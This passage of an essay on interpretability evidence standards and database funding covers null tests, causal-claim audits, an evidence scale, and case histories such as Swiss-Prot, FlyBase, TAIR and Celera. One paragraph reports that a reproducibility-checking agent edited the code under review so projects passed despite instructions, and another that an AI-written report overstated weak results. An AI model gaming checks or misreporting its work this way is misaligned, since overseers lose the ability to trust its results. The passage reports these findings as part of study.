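A latent might be active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text. The 20 strongest activations, which are the examples shown on the latent's page, are all in contracts, so the language model labels the latent "legal language". But only 300 of the 1,000 tokens are in legal text, and the rest are in recipes, game rules and instruction manuals. The latent responds to instructions about what someone must do, so "formal instructions" would be a more accurate label, though a less striking one.

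A label can also fail in the opposite way, when the latent doesn't activate on text that the label covers. The "starts with S" latent, for example, misses the word "short". Passages that activate the latent can't reveal this failure, because they don't include the missed cases. A tester has to write or find text that should activate the latent, then check whether it does.

Lan and colleagues list both problems among the common pitfalls of interpretability. They recommend testing explanations on altered inputs and new kinds of text, checking for cases the feature misses, and reporting negative results. For the imaginary latent, a tester might try contracts, recipes, and contracts rewritten as stories. If the label predicted activity on both kinds of contract but not on the recipes, the test would expose the mistake. A language model that wrote the label should not also write the test passages,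 since it might overlook the same cases again.

### Would a random network pass?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the pictures. The researchers had run a great many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

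*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Several of the field's main methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as automated explanation did for the random copy of GPT-2. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove these results, because a random network still carries real information about its input.

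They propose a *null test*. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then counts how many copies, k, score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which measures how surprising the real score would be if training had made no difference, is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If six match it, p is 7/21, or about 0.33, and the result is no evidence that the method found something the network had learned.

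Méloux and colleagues tried this on *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Some probes read whether a film review was positive from the layers of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than random guessing on every layer, but on none did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The words alone indicate much of the sentiment, and a random network preserves enough information about them for a probe to use. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

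A third experiment had a more positive result. In the small model Pythia 160M, probes could read a place's location from its name, and much of this information was already present before the first layer. But by the last layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on versions with random layers, so the null test distinguished information the layers had computed from information they had received.

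Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating a random network is a low bar. Testing a circuit by removing parts can also mislead. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Removing either part leaves the output unchanged, so the other looks like the whole circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since the two are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only B can't explain. Doing the same with B rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit containing both fits every test.

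Real networks have many such backup routes, and researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will expose them. Until they do, Méloux and colleagues want papers to report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of choosing one. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas rather than test them. That exemption seems right, but a database should label the results as exploratory.

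An archive could run null tests for its depositors. For automated explanations, each random copy of a model would need its own small dictionary, so testing every public dictionary would take a lot of compute. Testing each labelling method once per model would take far less and would show whether a high explanation score means anything.

### Do papers support their causal claims?

The toy network's problem also arises in published papers. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between measuring what an intervention changed and establishing why. A researcher who replaces part of a model's activity and gets a different answer has shown that the intervention affects the answer. To conclude that this part is the mechanism, the researcher must also assume that the intervention did not activate another route. In one experiment they cite, changing a model's activity along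 the supposed feature direction had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

They audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a measure of success to support a causal claim, without separating the two. The other two papers were about how these methods fail.

A second audit covered 30 papers and also found no sections on assumptions. This adds very little, because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would hardly ever mention such a section. The coders also agreed on only 57 per cent of the papers when judging how fully each one disclosed its assumptions. The first audit is better evidence, although one person chose the codes and the papers were not a random sample.

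The remedy is sensible even if the size of the problem is uncertain. Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions were false. A database could ask for the same information on its circuit submission form.

Other errors appear only when someone runs the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads a project's report and code, reruns the experiments and tries the findings on new data or models. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 written by people. More than 90 per cent failed at least one reproducibility check.

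The checks included minor faults such as duplicated code, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, so the 90 per cent figure is not the share of results that were wrong. Some of the faults were serious, though. One AI-written report said that its results "strongly" supported a known circuit, although the circuit preserved −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, which means it slightly favoured the wrong answer. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts. A third project calculated its main score from the first 20 examples without disclosing it.

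Three of the researchers assessed the same projects by hand, one person per project. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems they found, and 51 that they missed. They took 2.2 hours on average to review a project, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for AI-written projects and about an hour for the others. When it could read only the report, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80 per cent to about half that.

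In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the code it was checking to make the project pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and had a separate agent check its replications. Current agents are probably more capable, but an archive should still give them read-only copies of the files and have people check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

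### Keeping track of what depends on what

Finding an error helps little if later work still relies on the claim. Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers could review a result at any time, not just before publication, and link each claim to the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims it depends on. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would lower its rating of the claims that rest on it and alert the people who follow them. Corrections in biological databases can fail to reach copied annotations because such links are missing.

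Suppose a deception monitor relies on a latent whose label is based on a test that used the wrong version of the dictionary. With the links in place, whoever finds the mistake could warn the people running the monitor. Without the links, those people would have to notice a comment on a page they had no reason to revisit.

Researchers could also attach probabilities to claims and have software combine them. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, it has about a 77 per cent chance of surviving. Real assumptions are rarely independent, and people would disagree about the percentages. Lan and colleagues treat the scores only as suggestions and would let users keep their own versions of the links. The links would be useful without scores, so a database could start with the links alone. Software could create many of them automatically, because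 an attribution graph already refers to particular latents.

Lan and colleagues answer three objections besides those about the field's youth and pace. One is that a method needs no audit if it steers a model well, because practical success is enough. They reply that someone still has to define "well" and check that the test resembles real use. This reply is convincing for safety tools, which can work on every available test and still fail in the case that matters.

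The remaining objections are that standards would discourage original work and that good practice is too hard to define. The proposed answer to both is to keep the requirements few, justify each one, and report uncertainty when a study can't meet them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who decides when users disagree. For that, the proposal is to use votes and views restricted to verified experts. ClinVar's approach seems safer because a record can show a conflict for years without a vote to settle it.

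### An evidence scale for features and circuits

A database could combine these checks in one scale. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Evidence for a feature's label | Evidence for a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Automated | A language model wrote the label from examples | Software proposed the circuit |
| 1. Predictive | The label predicts activity on new text, including weak activity and near misses, and the method passes a null test | The circuit reproduces the behaviour on new prompts and does better than random circuits of the same size |
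| 2. Causal | Changing the feature alters the output as predicted, and comparable changes elsewhere do not | Disrupting the circuit alters the behaviour as predicted, and comparable disruption elsewhere does not |
| 3. Robust | The result holds for other seeds, prompts and measures of success, and the record lists its assumptions | The same, and also for other reasonable ways of finding the circuit |
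| 4. Replicated | Another team repeats the causal tests with its own code | The same |

The evidence level should apply to each claim rather than to a whole circuit, since one part of an explanation may have better support than another. Separate marks should show whether anyone disputes the claim and whether a person has reviewed it. If one number combined all three, a popular label could outrank a well-tested one. Levels should also be able to fall, because a new test can overturn an old result.

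The GPT-2 Small circuit for identifying who receives something is a useful test case because several people have re-examined it. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The original researchers intervened on attention heads and measured how the model's preference for the right name changed, so the claim that these heads affect the answer belongs at about level 2.

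The claim that they form the model's circuit for the task has weaker support. Mahale's finding that the circuit depends on the analyst's settings counts against it. The stricter retest on LessWrong does too, though the person who ran it was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Lin and Liu add that the original paper assumed, without saying so, that the circuit includes every route and that the interventions did not activate other routes.

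A database could also record this broader claim at level 2, but should mark the claim as disputed and link to the retest. The AI-written attempt to replicate this work, which produced the −4.2 per cent result, should not affect the level until someone has checked its code. To reach level 3, the claim would need a version of the circuit that survives changes in prompts, settings and the measure of success. If only some of the heads survived, the database could raise only those heads to level 3.

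## Who pays for a database after its first grants?

Evidence levels and labels stay useful only while someone keeps them up to date. This can mean paying staff for decades, but most research grants last three to five years. *Longevity of biological databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) followed 326 databases for 18 years. By the end, about 62 per cent were no longer available, and a further 14 per cent were available but no longer updated. Most of the survivors were important to their institution's main work and received core funding from the institution.

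Palaeontology databases become inactive even sooner. According to *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases*, nearly half did so within five years, which is also the length of many large grants, and fewer than 15 per cent lasted ten years. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* found that 26 of 79 databases had become completely unavailable. Some of these losses did little harm because another database covered the same material, but other lost databases held curated information that someone would now have to collect again.

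Research grants are a poor fit for databases, as Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018) explain in *Funding knowledgebases*. Reviewers reward novelty, so a database has to compete with new research projects, many of which could not happen without it. To win grants, its staff add new features, which make it more expensive to run.

### How Swiss-Prot survived

The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Swiss-Prot as a research project from 1986. By 1996 the database had become too much of a service to qualify for research grants, and its staff had two months to find other money or close it. *Bioinformatics on a national scale* (Baillie Gerritsen, Palagi and Durinx, 2017) reports that life scientists, including several Nobel laureates, sent more than 2,500 messages of support, that *Nature*, *Science* and the Swiss press covered the story, and that a few Swiss politicians helped to secure two years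 of interim funding.

In March 1998 five research leaders founded the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which gave Swiss-Prot a permanent home. The government would pay half the costs through the institute. A new company, Geneva Bioinformatics, would raise the rest by selling licences to commercial users, while academics kept free access. Gabella and colleagues put the fees at €2,500 for a small company and up to €90,000 for the largest. The licences brought in far more than the government contributed, and the database more than quadrupled in six years.

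The fees worked partly because they were compulsory. Companies told Swiss-Prot they preferred a licence because a voluntary contribution was hard to defend in an annual budget. In the early 2000s Swiss-Prot joined European and American partners to form UniProt, won an NIH grant and became free for everyone again.

Swiss-Prot was already famous when its money ran out. A newer or smaller database could not count on receiving 2,500 letters of support, and even Swiss-Prot needed two more years to secure a lasting funding arrangement.

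### Subscriptions at TAIR and paid downloads at KEGG

The Arabidopsis Information Resource, or TAIR, is the main knowledgebase for thale cress. In 2009 its staff learned that the US National Science Foundation would cut their funding by 25 per cent a year and end it in 2013. The four people still working there founded a non-profit company, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging for subscriptions to TAIR in January 2014.

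*Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) describes how TAIR set its subscription prices. TAIR charged universities by usage rather than size, because the two often differed. Dartmouth College, for example, used the database heavily, while the much larger Florida State University did not. Within a year, subscriptions brought in $860,000 annually, close to TAIR's budget when it opened in 1999, and 98 per cent of academic institutions renewed.

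Charging did not drive many users away from TAIR. Between autumn 2013 and autumn 2015, visits fell by about 2 per cent, while page views rose. Only about half of the internet addresses used to visit it in September 2015 belonged to subscribing institutions, but other visitors could still view a few pages a month.

Subscriptions have funded TAIR for more than a decade. *Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 220 institutional and 517 individual subscribers by August 2025. The income paid for a new website and helped TAIR coordinate a new version of the Arabidopsis reference genome, although curators work more slowly than they did when grant funding was at its peak. Curated data become free after a year, with copies on Zenodo, a general research archive. Individuals also get 50 free units a year. Each page uses one unit, and a file of recent data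 uses 25.

Surviving on subscriptions, as TAIR has, is probably the best outcome available to a database that loses its grant, but few others could do the same. TAIR had more than 60,000 users a month and no close substitute when it began charging. Its subscriptions come largely from university libraries and government agencies, so a general cut in research spending would still hurt it.

When KEGG's funding fell, it began charging academics to download its files in bulk but left its web pages free for them to browse. Companies had to pay for both. Reiser and colleagues reported in a 2016 paper that a new grant in 2014 covered about a third of KEGG's costs and subscriptions covered the rest.

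KEGG's division between free lookups and paid bulk downloads is reasonable for a biologist who looks up one pathway at a time. It would be a poor choice for interpretability, where researchers often need thousands of latents at once to compare dictionaries or test a labelling method. The same paywall would mainly keep out the people most able to find errors.

### How FlyBase lost its grant

FlyBase had relied since 1992 on one grant from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH. By 2025 the grant was worth more than $2 million a year. Harvard University held it and shared the money with teams at Indiana University, the University of Cambridge and the University of New Mexico. NIH had renewed the grant in April 2024, and it should have run until January 2029.

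In May 2025 the US government cancelled more than $2 billion in funding to Harvard. FlyBase's grant ended too, for reasons unrelated to its work. The FlyBase teams at Cambridge and Indiana also lost their shares of the grant, although neither university was a target.

Harvard paid its FlyBase staff for a few months, then refused to continue. On 11 August eight employees, about a third of the FlyBase team, learned that they would lose their jobs, according to The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team*. Brian Calvi, who leads the Indiana team, warned that the website could stay online for a while but would "quickly get stale" without more work.

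FlyBase appealed to fly researchers in an open letter. The Cambridge team found enough money for one to two years from European laboratories, the Wellcome Trust and its own university. The Indiana team covered one year with a colleague's reserve funds and an NIH supplement to the university's fly stock centre. The American side also raised about $150,000 in donations, as The Transmitter reported in *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. The donations included a large gift from someone who had read about the layoffs, but totalled less than the old grant had provided in a month.

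Even willing donors had trouble paying, because many researchers can't donate their grant money. They can often spend it on a service, so FlyBase had to set up a way to invoice them for access. FlyBase had previously collected user fees through Harvard, but that income stopped along with the grant.

In September 2025 a judge ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally in cancelling Harvard's funding. Most of the university's money soon returned, but FlyBase did not get its funding back until March 2026. Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* explains that NIH restored it only for the American teams. The curators in Cambridge, England, remained unfunded and asked laboratories for $250 per fly researcher per year. FlyBase warned that without these contributions it would "become frozen in its current state and become progressively less useful".

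At that price, 8,000 researchers would have to pay to replace a $2 million grant. FlyBase has served more than 4,000 laboratories, so that means an average of two people from each. The Cambridge team needs only part of that sum, but voluntary payments have rarely come from so many users. Virtual Fly Brain, a separate database of the fly's nervous system, gets many of its records through FlyBase. Without FlyBase, it would stop receiving new ones by that route.

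### Would merging databases save enough?

FlyBase's long-term plan is to join the Alliance of Genome Resources, which is combining the databases for several model organisms. NIH has supported the merger for nearly a decade, and the FlyBase team hopes to complete its part by 2028. Each database has had its own website, search tools and gene pages, all similar to the others', so sharing them should save money.

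The merger will save less on curation, because curators still have to read the papers on each organism. It also does little to reduce dependence on NIH, which was the main funder of the fly, zebrafish, mouse and rat databases when Gabella and colleagues compared their funding in 2018. A cut to the Alliance's funding could now affect all of them at once.

Spreading a database's staff across several universities gives little protection when they share one grant. FlyBase's team in Cambridge, England, had a different employer but still lost its money because of a dispute in Massachusetts. To survive such a dispute, each team would need some income that did not pass through the others.

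### Why UniProt's value doesn't pay its bills

UniProt costs €14.6 million a year to run and provides benefits worth €373 million to €565 million, or 26 to 39 times the cost, according to CSIL's *The Socio-Economic Value of UniProt* (2025). About 70 per cent of the cost goes to human expertise. The benefits come mainly from time that users save. EMBL-EBI's *Measuring the value and impact of UniProt* puts the average saving at €3,513 to €5,475 per user each year.

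These estimates rely partly on a survey, and people find it hard to say how they would work without a tool they use all the time. In a study for EMBL-EBI, the European institute that helps run UniProt, users of its databases estimated that they saved 11 hours a week. That is more than a quarter of a normal working week, so it may well be too high. But even if CSIL's lower estimate for UniProt were ten times too high, the benefits would still be more than twice the cost.

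Researchers and companies around the world get those benefits without having to pay. Each funder would also prefer another funder to pay. In 2017 the Swiss government paid 38.7 per cent of UniProt's costs, although Switzerland accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its use. China accounted for 9.7 per cent, but nearly all the money came from Switzerland, the United States and the member states of EMBL, the European laboratory that includes EMBL-EBI.

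Gabella and colleagues worked out how UniProt might raise €20 million a year in other ways. Their estimates are rough, but they rule out some popular ideas.

| Source of money | What it might raise, or what it would take |
|---|---|
| Donations at Wikipedia's rate | About €115,000 |
| Advertising | At most €1.3 million |
| User subscriptions | €20 a month from each of 83,000 users |
| Company licences | €500 to €10,000 a year from each of more than 15,000 companies |
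| A share of research funding | 0.1 per cent of the life science budgets of five large funders |

Subscriptions and licences could cover the full cost, but UniProt would no longer be free for everyone, and other databases might have to stop copying its data. Gabella and colleagues prefer the last option, which they call the infrastructure model. Funders would set aside a fixed share of their research budgets, and an independent body would distribute it among databases. They estimate that 1 per cent from the five funders would support all the core databases in the life sciences, at about €190 million a year.

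This is the most convincing of the proposals, because the money would grow with the amount of research and databases would no longer compete with experiments for funding. Funders would still have to agree on who pays. If all five gave the same percentage, NIH would pay more than three quarters of the total. Eight years later, *The missing link in FAIR data policy* (Farrell and Tosatto, 2026) was still asking funders to set aside about 1 per cent.

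### Can funders and hosts share the risk?

The Global Biodata Coalition brings research funders together to solve this problem. It has identified the Global Core Biodata Resources, including UniProt, that the life sciences depend on most. The coalition's scientific head, Guy Cochrane, says in *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* that many heavily used databases still rely on short-term grants from a few funders. The coalition planned to run pilot projects in 2026 on different ways to pay for databases, and to recruit more funders that year.

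The coalition is well placed to decide which databases funders should protect first, and could persuade countries that use a database heavily to contribute. But being on its list of core resources does not guarantee a database any money, and the list does little for the small databases that shut down most often. Pilots are useful only if the members then commit to a budget.

Federated hosting is another way to spread the risk. *A decentralized future for the open-science databases* (Sharma, Munteanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a federation as a network of independent organisations that keep their own data but follow common standards. ELIXIR, a European network of this kind, has 25 nodes. In the Federated European Genome-phenome Archive, each country stores sensitive human data under its own laws and shares only descriptions of the data with the others.

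If one node in a federation closes, the others can continue, but its data survive only if another node has a copy. GenBank exchanges data daily with its European and Japanese partners, which provides such copies. Sharma and colleagues note that more than 20 other resources at GenBank's parent centre are only partially shared. They propose a worldwide federation with copies in several regions, but acknowledge that members would differ in resources and that someone would have to coordinate them.

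When TAIR's grant was ending, plant biologists tried to federate the work itself by creating Araport, a portal to which independently funded projects would supply data and tools. Araport added useful kinds of data but still got most of its curated gene descriptions from TAIR. In a federation, it is easier to divide up the hosting than to get someone to do the routine curation.

### What does it cost to run Neuronpedia?

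Neuronpedia lists six supporters: Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. Most are charitable funders or channels for donations, and Anthropic is an AI company. Having six supporters looks safer than relying on a single grant, as FlyBase did, but it gives less protection if several of them depend on the same donors or if they all lose interest in interpretability at once. A company might also stop paying when its research changes direction, even if it never tries to influence what the site publishes.

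An estimate shows where the money would probably go. The prices and quantities below are illustrative assumptions, not Neuronpedia's accounts.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 5 terabytes at $25 per terabyte a month | $1,500 |
| Running models | 10 graphics chips at $2 an hour, all year | $175,200 |
| Staff | 3 people at $200,000 each | $600,000 |

The total is about $777,000, and 77 per cent of it goes to staff. Five full-time reviewers at $50 an hour would add $425,000. Storing the data costs almost nothing by comparison, so a promise to keep the files online would leave most of these costs unpaid.

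Traffic could raise the cost of running Neuronpedia. Bots from AI companies slowed TAIR for its human users, and TAIR's staff now block many of the bots. Neuronpedia's team can't simply do the same, because they want researchers to use the site through AI agents. They can at least direct anyone who wants a lot of data to the site's bulk downloads.

Neuronpedia could also charge heavy users for computing while keeping the data free. Gabella and colleagues describe a similar model, in which anyone can access the data on a cloud service but must pay to process it. They consider it incompatible with open access in biology, where people need the service to use the data. That objection is weaker for Neuronpedia, because researchers can run their own copy. A free yearly allowance like TAIR's would protect students and occasional users from the charges.

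A full subscription would probably fail for Neuronpedia, because a rival could offer the same pages for free. Neuronpedia also has far fewer potential subscribers than TAIR, and its users would have less reason to renew as they moved on to new models.

A fixed share of research funding would suit interpretability better. If funders spent $100 million a year on the field, 1 per cent would be $1 million, enough to cover the estimate above and about half the cost of the five reviewers. A handful of funders pay for much of this work, so they could agree on a percentage far more easily than national governments. They should commit the money for at least five years and give long notice before stopping. TAIR had four years to find an alternative, but Swiss-Prot had only two months and FlyBase had no notice.

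### The National Deep Inference Fabric's public grant

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) started with a grant from the US National Science Foundation to Northeastern University. Public money gives NDIF some independence from the AI companies whose models it runs. It also gives NDIF the same weakness as FlyBase, since a dispute between the government and the host university could stop the work. The same agency stopped funding TAIR while it was still heavily used.

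A copy of NDIF's files would not replace it, because NDIF mainly provides computing. Researchers with their own hardware could keep using NNsight, but the rest would have to go back to smaller models.

Funders could reduce this risk by giving some of the money to researchers as computing credits. NIH began testing this in 2015 with vouchers that researchers could spend at any cloud provider that met its standards. If NDIF and one or two other hosts accepted the same credits and ran the same software, a researcher could switch when one closed. The credits would still need more than one funder, since NIH's scheme depended entirely on NIH.

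### What would survive a shutdown?

Databases often close without a plan. *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals* describes how one NIH institute shut down VEuPathDB, a group of databases on parasites and other organisms, within a few months. Its authors know of no funder that provides guidelines for closing a database or a place to keep what remains of it. They recommend building databases on standard files from the start, because files are easier to move to a general archive than a specialized server is.

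Neuronpedia has prepared for closure better than many biological databases. Its donation page, *Decode*, says that its code and data have an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish them. Permission to republish matters as much as having copies. GISAID's users, for example, may hold many of its sequences, but they could not publish them as a replacement if it closed.

Mirrors, licences and exports would still save only some of what researchers use:

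| Part of Neuronpedia | Would it survive? |
|---|---|
| Published labels, activations and graphs | Yes, up to the date of the last complete copy |
| Website and tools | Yes, if someone sets up the code and maintains it |
| Live tests of latents | Only if someone pays for the computing and can still get the model |
| Links in papers | Only if whoever controls the web address redirects them |
| Descriptions stored on an uploader's own server | Only if someone has copied them separately |
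| The staff's knowledge | Mostly not |

Saving a working copy of a database is harder than saving its files, but it is possible. *Simple re-instantiation of small databases using cloud computing* showed in 2013 that researchers could store a small database together with its software and restart it cheaply in the cloud. For Neuronpedia, the stored copy would also need the exact model weights, and the models' developers set the terms for those.

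Staff knowledge is the most expensive part of a database to replace. When TAIR began its new version of the thale cress genome, everyone who had worked on the earlier versions had left. The data had survived, but the team had to learn the methods from online documentation, videos and colleagues elsewhere. In interviews for Imker's *Sustainability during instability* (2025), people from nine long-lived databases also expected funding cuts to reduce expertise in their fields.

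Small projects often depend on one person. A database of marine microfossils at Berlin's natural history museum had intermittent funding and only one expert to maintain it. Researchers lost access to the database after a cyberattack on the museum. Neuronpedia relies heavily on Johnny Lin, whose departure could do as much damage as the loss of a funder. At least two other people should be able to restore the whole site from a backup, and they should practise doing so.

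The cheapest protection would be to keep two complete copies at institutions in different countries, with different funders and separate administrator accounts. Each copy would cost about $1,500 a year in storage at the price assumed above, plus a little staff time. The copies should include the dictionaries on Hugging Face, because their owners can delete the originals.

Interest in old models fades, so not everything needs a working website for ever. Neuronpedia could turn its oldest dictionaries into plain files with permanent identifiers and spend the savings on models that researchers still use. Before switching off the live tests, it should run them once more on the latents that published papers rely on and save the results.

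## What happens when companies hold the data?

Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun Neuronpedia's attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with a perfect backup of the site, because only Anthropic has the model's weights. Geneticists faced a milder version of this problem in 2001, when the company Celera Genomics published a paper on the human genome in *Science* but kept the sequence on its own website. Many were angry, partly because Celera's publicly funded rivals had agreed five years earlier to give their data away almost immediately.

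### Releasing DNA within a day

In February 1996, about 50 people met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing stage of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the genome of the worm *C. elegans*, proposed that the large centres release human sequence as they produced it. The resulting *Bermuda Principles* called for centres to post stretches longer than 1,000 bases on their websites, preferably every day, and to send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. American funders had previously given centres up to six months to release their data.

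*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to worm researchers, who shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Daily release also made it harder to patent genes that nobody yet understood, and it kept the big centres from exploiting the sequence before everyone else. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, the centres endorsed a further check in 1997, in which they would swap raw data, reassemble one another's sequences and look for discrepancies.

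The geneticist Maynard Olson objected to the principles. He boycotted the meeting and argued that scientists needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was working properly. Some centres were still releasing data only quarterly in 1997. But NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants.

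They also put pressure on other countries. Germany let its researchers keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of German companies three months of privileged access. American officials warned in 1997 that a programme with such restrictions was not really part of the Human Genome Project. By 1998, the German research ministry had dropped the restrictions for human sequencing. It later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it could not trace any patents to the companies' head start, although the policy had been too brief to be a good test.

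### Celera's terms

In May 1998 Craig Venter and colleagues announced the company that became Celera. They planned to sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project, release data every three months and sell access to a database. When the public project's leaders objected to the delay, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

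Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the public project, warned Congress that Celera might change its mind if its business needs changed. He was right to worry, because as far as Williams (2012) could establish in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, Celera released the vast majority of its data only with the 2001 paper.

California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* describes the terms that Celera and *Science* agreed on for that paper. Academics could download a limited amount of sequence each week for free. They could publish and patent their discoveries, but not pass the data to competing database companies. To get a full copy on disc, they needed a senior university official to co-sign the request. Scientists at companies could look at the data but not use them commercially. *Science* would keep a complete copy in escrow in case Celera broke the agreement.

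*Celera to stop charging for genome data* gives the weekly download limit as one million bases. At that rate, downloading all 2.9 billion bases of the human genome would have taken about 56 years. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for proper access to the database.

### Was a restricted paper better than none?

Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, thought so. He argued that the genome was an exceptional case and that readers could still get the data they needed to check the paper's conclusions. Bruce Alberts, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, at first hoped the deal would encourage other companies to release data, but he told Smaglik (2000) that the terms for commercial scientists looked unworkable.

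Ewan Birney and Sean Eddy, who analyzed genomes computationally, replied that Kennedy was thinking of biologists who study one gene at a time. In Birney (2000), *An open letter to bioinformatics researchers*, they pointed out that researchers like themselves combine sequences from many sources and publish the result, which Celera could treat as forbidden redistribution. They could not imagine Celera letting them add its data to Pfam, the database of protein families. They also recalled Russ Doolittle's discovery that a cancer-causing viral gene resembled one involved in normal cell growth, which he could make only because he had a single collection of published sequences to search.

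Birney and Eddy accepted that Celera had every right to keep its data private. They objected to the company receiving scientific credit for a paper while denying other scientists the data they needed to build on the work. This is a stronger argument than Kennedy's, because checking a published conclusion is only one reason to share data.

They were also right about the precedent. In *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, Kennedy told Russo that the deal was "an aberration", but would not rule out another. In April 2002 *Science* published the agricultural company Syngenta's rice genome on similar terms. Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002) reports that Kennedy again called the case exceptional, this time because rice is the world's most important food crop. He also admitted there was no system for checking whether users kept to the terms. The director of the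 International Rice Research Institute welcomed the deal because it would help researchers who work for the world's poorest people.

The Celera paper helped prompt a National Research Council inquiry, published as *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003). The National Academies' summary of the report describes publishing as a "quid pro quo" in which authors receive credit for disclosing their findings in a form that others can build on. They may keep the rest of a database private if their conclusions don't depend on it. The rule is sensible, but it would have helped Celera very little because its paper was about the whole genome.

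### What the restrictions cost

Celera's 2001 draft included 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, or about 6 per cent of all known human genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Until the project sequenced one of these genes, anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate with Celera.

Williams compared the Celera genes with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, an average of 1.2 papers had linked each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. Some of this gap arose because the public project had sequenced the most promising genes first. After allowing for that, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to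 30 per cent.

Researchers published more papers on a gene in the first year after it became public. Scientists' knowledge of the genes that Celera held for an extra year stayed roughly a year behind. Academics could study all of these genes for free, so even fairly light restrictions may discourage researchers.

Williams does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company's announcement, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003. If competition caused that change, the benefit could easily outweigh the loss on 6 per cent of genes.

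Once the public sequence was complete, Celera had much less to sell. Agres reports in *Dueling Databases* that the company closed its subscription service in 2005 and put 30 billion bases of human, rat and mouse data in GenBank.

Anyone with enough money could sequence human DNA, so competition made Celera's data public within a few years. Competition won't do the same for a closed model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nobody can recreate it. Even if a public project had Anthropic's training data and code, a second training run would probably produce a model with different weights.

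### Reading Claude's graphs and rerunning Gemma's

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to investigate ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it plans ahead and avoids making up answers. Neuronpedia displays these graphs, and readers can click on the features, regroup them and judge whether the connections support Anthropic's account. But in June 2025, shortly after the site introduced its graph tool, readers could generate new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, according to Lin. The site has since added other open-weight models, but it can't add Claude without Anthropic's help.

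A reader who suspects that a planning feature in Haiku has the wrong label can't test the feature on new text or switch it off. Outsiders also can't tell whether the published prompts were typical or just the ones that produced the clearest graphs. Anthropic may have been careful about both the labels and the choice of prompts, but readers can't check.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries describe models that anyone can download. Outsiders can repeat the Dallas experiment, try it with another state, or train a second set of transcoders to see whether the "Texas" features recur. But these models are the easier case. Google keeps the weights of its more capable Gemini models private, and Gemma Scope gives outsiders no direct evidence about them.

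### Why companies keep weights private

A model's weights are most of what an AI company sells. A rival with a copy could offer the same service without paying to train the model. Dictionaries and graphs reveal less, but could still show something about a model's design.

Findings from interpretability can be valuable too. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* advertises a service that looks for scientific discoveries inside other companies' models. Goodfire examined a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, found that it relied mainly on DNA fragment lengths, and built a simpler test from that finding. A company could reasonably want to keep such a finding to itself. Goodfire does share some results, including a free database of predictions for the 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar.

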